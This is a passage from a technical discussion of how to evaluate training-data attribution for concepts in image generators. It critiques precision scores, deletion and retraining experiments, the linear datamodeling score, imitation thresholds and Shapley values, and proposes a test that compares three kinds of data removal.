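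Indirect sources seem to be common in language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern. They kept the test sentences that a model got right only when it had trained on the pattern, then checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained that pattern. For the largest model, the best precision@10 was 86% for one pattern but only 30% for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself".

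Most of the sentences that counted as wrong were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it shows that "boy" goes with "his". For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences from one method mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both.

Looking relevant doesn't prove influence either. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a parallel study by William Dai and others that did retrain the model. Removing the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so at least some "wrong" examples do teach a model the pattern.

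The results on reflexives also give some support to precision as a measure. BM25 scored 100% on them, far above the influence methods, and removing the sentences with reflexives had reduced the larger models' accuracy to chance or below. The larger models therefore needed those sentences as a group, so a method that mostly missed them was missing important sources.

For images, a simple improvement would be to ask the judge both whether the image shows a jaguar and whether it shows any big cat. If nearly all the "wrong" images for jaguars were leopards and tigers, the ranking would clearly not be random. Researchers would still have to retrain the model without those images to find out whether it had learned from them or Concept-TRAK had merely confused similar animals.

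### What to report with a precision score

- **Prevalence:** the number of candidate images that show each concept, from a count that people have checked. A judge that wrongly accepted just 0.1% of images would find about 100 false jaguars in a pool of 100,000, which would swamp four real ones.
- **Ceiling:** the highest score that the pool allows for each concept, especially when comparing rare concepts with common ones.
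- **Judge error:** sensitivity and specificity on hand-labelled images, including the lookalikes that each method tends to return.
- **Intervals:** a range for every score, calculated by resampling whole generated pictures.
- **Text-search baseline:** the score of a plain caption search on the same pool, with the same judge.
- **Recall:** the share of all the images with the concept that the method finds. If the pool has 1,000 cats, a perfect top ten includes only 1% of them, which is little help to a developer who needs to remove every unsafe image.

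## Does removing the top-ranked images remove the concept?

Counterfactual retraining comes closest to measuring whether a ranking's top images drive the concept. This means deleting those images from the training set, training the model again, and checking how often the new model still produces the concept. A caption search would pass this test only if the images it found helped the model produce the concept.

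Neither Park and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues have run this test for a concept in an image generator. A few experiments come close, but their results are hard to interpret.

### Snakes without the top 10,000 images

The earliest of these experiments used image classifiers. Konz and colleagues ranked a classifier's training images by their influence on a linear probe, then removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The training set was a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 photographs, so the largest deletion removed about 8% of it. They then retrained the networks on the remaining images and fitted new probes to the same hidden layer. The new probes detected snakes, and transitions from fine detail to a smooth area, as accurately as before. The researchers also tried probes limited to a few activations, which they expected to be more sensitive, but these stayed accurate too.

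They conclude that a network learns a concept from a broad range of images rather than from a few special ones. The attribution scores fit this explanation, since most images of a concept had similar scores. If every snake image matters about equally, removing some of them should make little difference.

The small number of snakes makes this explanation less convincing. The network's training data contained only 2,187 snakes, all of which were in the probe's training set. If the ranking had put all the snakes first, every one of them would have been removed, along with nearly 8,000 other images. So either many snakes ranked too low to be removed, or networks that had seen few or no snakes still passed the test.

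The second possibility is quite plausible, because Konz and colleagues did not remove any images from the probe's own training set. Each new probe could learn from all 2,187 snake images, including any that the network was not trained on. A network trained on lizards, fish and coils of rope would probably respond to scales and long curved shapes, and a probe could combine those responses to detect snakes. A useful control would be to delete every image labelled as a snake from the network's training set. If the probe's accuracy still stayed the same, the test could not detect the loss of the concept, and its result would not be evidence about the ranking.

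The other concept had only 20 images to check its probe, so accuracy could change only in steps of five percentage points. Konz and colleagues say this is why probes on the same network scored identically after different deletions. They also suspected that the probe only detects edges. If so, most of the training images could teach this concept.

### Deleting a style of painting

Zhang and colleagues ran two deletion tests on a generator, using a set of paintings in two styles, ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints) and post-impressionism. In the first, they deleted all the images in one style and retrained. For comparison, they retrained without the same number of randomly chosen images, taken equally from both styles. They then measured how well each model predicted the noise in held-out paintings, using identical noise for every model, and calculated

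$$\Delta_c=\big[L^{D_c}(Q_c)-L^{R}(Q_c)\big]-\big[L^{D_c}(Q_{\neg c})-L^{R}(Q_{\neg c})\big]$$

Here $L$ is the average squared error, $D_c$ is the model trained without style $c$, and $R$ is the model trained after random deletion. $Q_c$ is the set of held-out paintings in the deleted style, and $Q_{\neg c}$ is the set in the other style. The contrast was 1.269 thousandths for ukiyo-e and 1.458 thousandths for post-impressionism, so deleting a style increased the error on that style more than on the other.

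Only part of this contrast comes from damage to the deleted style. If the two styles were equally common, the training set without ukiyo-e kept every post-impressionist painting, while the randomly reduced set kept only half of them. The model trained without ukiyo-e was therefore probably better at post-impressionism, which makes the second bracket negative and the contrast larger.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment doesn't test a ranking, since they chose the images by their style labels. In their second test, they removed the images that CADT ranked highest and compared the result with balanced random deletion of the same number of images. Removing the top-ranked images moved the retrained models further from where they would otherwise have ended up, and in a more consistent direction. They show this in plots of the training loss and the models' parameters, but give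 no single measure of the effect's size.

CADT's top ten images on this dataset always matched the style of the generated picture. If the deleted images also came mostly from one style, deleting them left the training set unbalanced, whereas random deletion kept it balanced. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen images from any one style, such as ukiyo-e, might therefore have changed the models just as much.

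Neither test measured whether the model could still generate images in the style. It probably could, because the models were fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose original training data presumably included many images in both styles.

### A bus disappears but buses remain

The most thorough retraining tests concern whole pictures. In their 2024 work on unlearning, Wang and colleagues generated 110 pictures with a model trained on MS-COCO. For each picture and each attribution method, they trained new models from scratch without the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images that the method ranked highest.

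Wang and colleagues found that removing random images raised the loss on the generated picture by 3.5 thousandths, however many they removed. This rise presumably comes from the randomness of retraining, not from the missing images. As they removed more of the unlearning method's top images, the loss rose by 5.6, 6.7 and then 9.8 thousandths. They calculate that removing the top 500 did as much damage as removing about 57,500 random images, nearly half the dataset. Removing 500 images chosen by caption similarity had little effect, but removing 4,000 raised the loss by 5.5 thousandths.

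A single picture can therefore depend heavily on less than half a percent of the training data. To see whether the models had forgotten anything else, Wang and colleagues used the same starting noise to regenerate the original picture, pictures from the 100 most similar captions, and unrelated pictures. The table gives the average CLIP similarity between the old and new versions for 40 original pictures.

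| Images removed | Original picture | Similar captions | Unrelated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 4,000 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

In one case, the retrained model could no longer produce a particular bus but still drew other buses much as before. Pictures with similar captions began to change only after 4,000 images had been removed, and they changed far less than the original picture did.

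A ranking can therefore pass a whole-picture removal test even though the model can still draw the concept almost as well as before. The model may need a few hundred photographs to produce that bus but thousands to draw buses in general. Later tests of this kind, such as the one for TID, have the same limitation because they also check whether specific pictures change. This matters less for local attribution, because someone who asks about the character in one advertisement may only want to know where that version came from.

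### The linear datamodeling score

Deleting top-ranked images is expensive because every new ranking needs its own retrained model. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) reuses one set of retrained models for every method and every query, as follows:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, usually containing half the images each.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its utility, such as its loss on a generated picture.
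3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the images in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the measured utilities.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{V(\theta_{S_j})\big\}_j,\;\Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_j\Big)$$

where $S_j$ is the $j$th subset, $\theta_{S_j}$ is the model trained on it, $\tau_i$ is the score of training image $i$ and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. A score of 1 means that the attribution scores put the retrained models in exactly the right order. (If the utility is a loss, the sign has to be flipped so that a better model has a higher value.)

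Adding up the scores assumes that an image contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training set. Wang and colleagues avoided LDS because neither their method nor image similarity produces scores that add up this way.

Both concept papers reject LDS because of redundancy. Suppose 10,000 training images show cats, and about 600 are enough for a model to draw cats reliably. A random half of the training set will contain about 5,000 of the cat images, with a standard deviation of no more than 50. Nearly every subset will have between 4,850 and 5,150, so the models trained on these subsets will all draw cats equally well. Any differences in expected concept presence will come from the randomness of training, so even perfect attribution scores will have an LDS near zero.

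Park and colleagues make this argument in an appendix, but they describe the standard protocol as removing the most influential 50% of the images. The protocol draws its subsets at random, as they say earlier in the same appendix. The difference matters because removing the top half of a good ranking would remove all 10,000 cat images, and the concept would disappear. Some cat images would remain only if they made up more than half of the training set.

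Their example is eyeglasses, which are far rarer in CelebA-HQ than they say. Only about 3% of their training faces, or roughly 900, had glasses, so a random half of the training set would keep about 450 of them. A few training runs would show whether 450 faces are enough to learn glasses. If they aren't, LDS might work reasonably well for this concept.

Zhang and colleagues describe the random subsets correctly. They also say that LDS still suits questions about a single measured quantity, and that retraining on subsets would usefully complement their precision scores. They used LDS on 64 random halves of the paintings to tune DAS, one of the methods they compare with CADT. They could also have used models trained on those halves to test whether CADT's scores predict changes in style.

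### Would a more sensitive measure help?

One reply to the redundancy argument is to choose a utility that doesn't level off. Once 99% of a model's cats are recognisable, expected concept presence can barely rise, but the loss on pictures of cats might keep falling as the model sees more of them. The results on MS-COCO give this idea some support, because the loss on a generated picture rose steadily as Wang and colleagues removed more images, with no sign of a threshold.

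A graded utility may still not be enough for LDS. The score depends on differences between the subsets, and in the cat example the number of cats differs by only about 1% from one subset to the next, so the utility would have to respond to which cats are in the subset. This could work if a few images matter far more than the rest. If they all matter about equally, the randomness of training will probably hide the differences.

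Changing the subsets looks more promising. To test whether a method can tell more useful cat images from less useful ones, the subsets should all contain about the same number of cat images, close to the threshold, and differ only in which ones they include. If researchers instead kept every image without a cat and varied the number of cat images from 100 to 2,000, expected concept presence would vary a lot, but a caption search that scored every cat image 1 and every other image 0 would predict that variation very well.

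The other objection is the amount of computation required. Park and colleagues estimate that training a text-to-image model on MS-COCO to produce even minimally meaningful pictures takes about 8 GPU-days, and that LDS often needs 64 or more models. That comes to at least 512 GPU-days, or about 12,300 GPU-hours. But Wang and colleagues report using about 77,000 GPU-hours for their MS-COCO experiments, over six times as much. Each of their models took only about 16 hours to train, partly because they used a smaller network than Stable Diffusion's. The objection is even weaker for the coloured shapes and the small faces, where Park and colleagues trained the generators themselves.

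### How many images does a concept need?

The 600 in the cat example is the upper end of the 2024 estimate of how many training images a generator needs before it starts to imitate a face or an artist's style. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that study under a new title, adds a fourth model and a third training set and puts this imitation threshold between 200 and 700 images.

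They estimate the threshold without retraining anything. The 2024 version describes the method:

1. Choose many people or artists, from the obscure to the very famous.
2. Estimate how many training images show each one, by finding captions that contain the name and checking the images with a recognition model.
3. Generate pictures of each person, or in each artist's style, from five prompts.
4. Score how closely the generated pictures resemble the training images, using one model for faces and another for styles.
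5. Put the people or artists in order of their image counts, and find the first count at which the average score jumps.

The 2024 estimates for Stable Diffusion 1.1, the oldest model, were 112 images for classical artists, 198 for modern artists, 234 for politicians and 364 for celebrities. The estimates for Stable Diffusion 2.1 ranged from 185 for classical artists to 527 for celebrities. Some of these are below 200, so a model might be able to imitate an artist with 150 works in its training data, even though that is below the rounded range.

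As a check, 15 people rated how closely 100 generated pictures resembled 40 celebrities. Their ratings agreed with the estimated threshold 82.5% of the time.

The method compares different people, so it assumes that a model would imitate any two of them equally well if it were trained on the same number of images of each. Famous people may differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as the variety of their photographs. The estimates therefore don't directly measure the effect of deleting most of the images of one famous person. The final step also looks for a jump in the average, and it may find one even if imitation improves gradually.

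The 2024 version of Verma and colleagues' paper has evidence against another assumption, that every image of a concept contributes equally. One celebrity appeared in 706 images, well above the threshold, but was alone in only 6 of them, and the model imitated her poorly. Politicians had about twice as many solo photographs as celebrities, which may be why their threshold was lower. If models learn a face better from clear portraits than from group photographs, an attribution method could rank images by how much they contribute, even when there are thousands of them.

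Deletion tests can also mislead when captions spell a name in more than one way. In the study, an actress who seemed to have only 172 images was imitated well because another 12,177 had captions with a different spelling of her name. Someone who deleted only the images found by searching for the first spelling would have removed about 1% of the total, and might have concluded that the training images didn't matter.

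These thresholds come from generators trained on billions of images. A model trained on 118,000 photographs, with fewer other faces and objects to learn from, could need more or fewer images of a concept. Still, the estimates make it likely that the best-known characters and artists appear in large training sets far more often than the threshold.

### Sharing credit among interchangeable images

Leave-one-out scores can't divide the credit for a concept when the training set has far more images of it than the model needs, because every image scores close to zero. They also fail when there are just enough images. Suppose a model learns to draw cats if it trains on at least 600 images of them, and not otherwise. With exactly 600, removing any one image destroys the ability, so each image gets full credit and the scores add up to 600 times the effect being explained.

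Influence functions also have this problem because they estimate the effect of a small change to the training set. They can still rank images, since the loss may respond slightly to each one. But adding up 10,000 tiny effects could greatly underestimate the effect of removing all the images together. Concept-TRAK's scores are even less suitable for adding up, because normalisation discards the sizes of the gradients.

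Removing whole groups suits many practical questions better. An illustrator usually wants to know what all of her work contributed, and retraining a model without any of it would give an estimate. Retraining several would be better, because it would average out the randomness of training. Wang and colleagues point out that scoring images individually can miss interactions within a group. For example, removing one of two near-identical photographs does nothing if the other remains.

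Group removal still gives odd answers when several groups could each supply the concept. If the illustrator drew 5,000 of the 10,000 cats, the model could still learn the concept from the other 5,000, so her contribution would be zero, and so would everyone else's combined. If she drew 9,500 of them, removing her work would leave only 500, and she would get all the credit.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared gain, avoids this. An image's Shapley value is the change in utility from adding it, averaged over every order in which the training images could be added one at a time. In the cat example, only the 600th cat added changes the utility. Each of the 10,000 is equally likely to be that one, so each gets 1/10,000 of the total. The illustrator with 5,000 drawings gets half of the total, and the one with 9,500 gets 95%.

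This seems a fairer basis for payment, but it doesn't show a developer whether deleting the illustrator's work would stop the model from drawing cats. Group removal shows that it wouldn't. Measuring Shapley values by retraining also takes a lot of compute, because they depend on subsets of every size. In this example, only subsets with about 600 cats provide any information, and random halves of the training set never contain close to that number.

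### A test with three kinds of removal

A feasible test of a concept-level ranking would train models on three reduced datasets, each missing the same number of images:

- **Top-ranked:** the images that the attribution method puts first for the concept.
- **Random:** images chosen from the whole training set.
- **Random with the concept:** images chosen at random from those that show the concept.

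The researchers would then prompt each model for a few hundred images of the concept and use an independent classifier to count how many show it. The third group matters because without it, a method could succeed just by finding images that contain the concept, as a caption search does.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Top-ranked removal does the most damage | The method finds images that matter more than typical images of the concept |
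| Top-ranked removal and random removal with the concept do equal damage | The method is no better than looking up labels |
| Top-ranked removal does less damage than random removal with the concept | The method misses many important sources |
| No removal does any damage | Too many sources remain |

The choice of concept matters a lot. With 10,000 cat images and a threshold of 600, researchers would have to remove about 9,500 to see any effect. Any two selections of that size would share at least 9,000 images, so the top-ranked and random selections would be almost the same. A concept with about 1,000 images would work much better, because removing 500 would take it below the threshold and two independent selections would share only about 250. A few preliminary runs with different numbers of images could find the threshold for the model being tested.

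For common concepts, researchers could instead keep the top-ranked images and remove the concept's other images. They would train one model with only the 600 top-ranked cat images and another with only 600 random ones, keeping all the non-cat images in both training sets. If the first model drew better cats, the ranking would have identified unusually useful images, even though many cat images are redundant.

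MS-COCO would be a reasonable place to start because it has labels for 80 kinds of object, some rare and some very common. Training five models for each condition would help separate the effects of removal from the randomness of training. Ten concepts with the same number of images removed could share the five models with random removals and five trained on the full dataset. Each concept would need ten more models, making 110 in all. This would take 1,760 GPU-hours at 16 GPU-hours per model, or about 21,000 at 8 GPU-days per model. Even the higher figure is well under a third of what Wang and colleagues used.

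Measuring how the removal affects other concepts would also be useful. Photographs of cats often include sofas, so if the model became as much worse at generating sofas as cats, the method would have found pictures of living rooms. Where many top-ranked images lack the concept, as with the tigers that Concept-TRAK returned for jaguars, researchers could remove only those images. If the model's jaguars then became harder to recognise, that would be good evidence that the tigers were real sources.

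A trial with the coloured shapes would take even less compute. Training a model without the blue circles and then prompting it for red triangles would show whether methods have been getting lower precision scores for finding a real cause.
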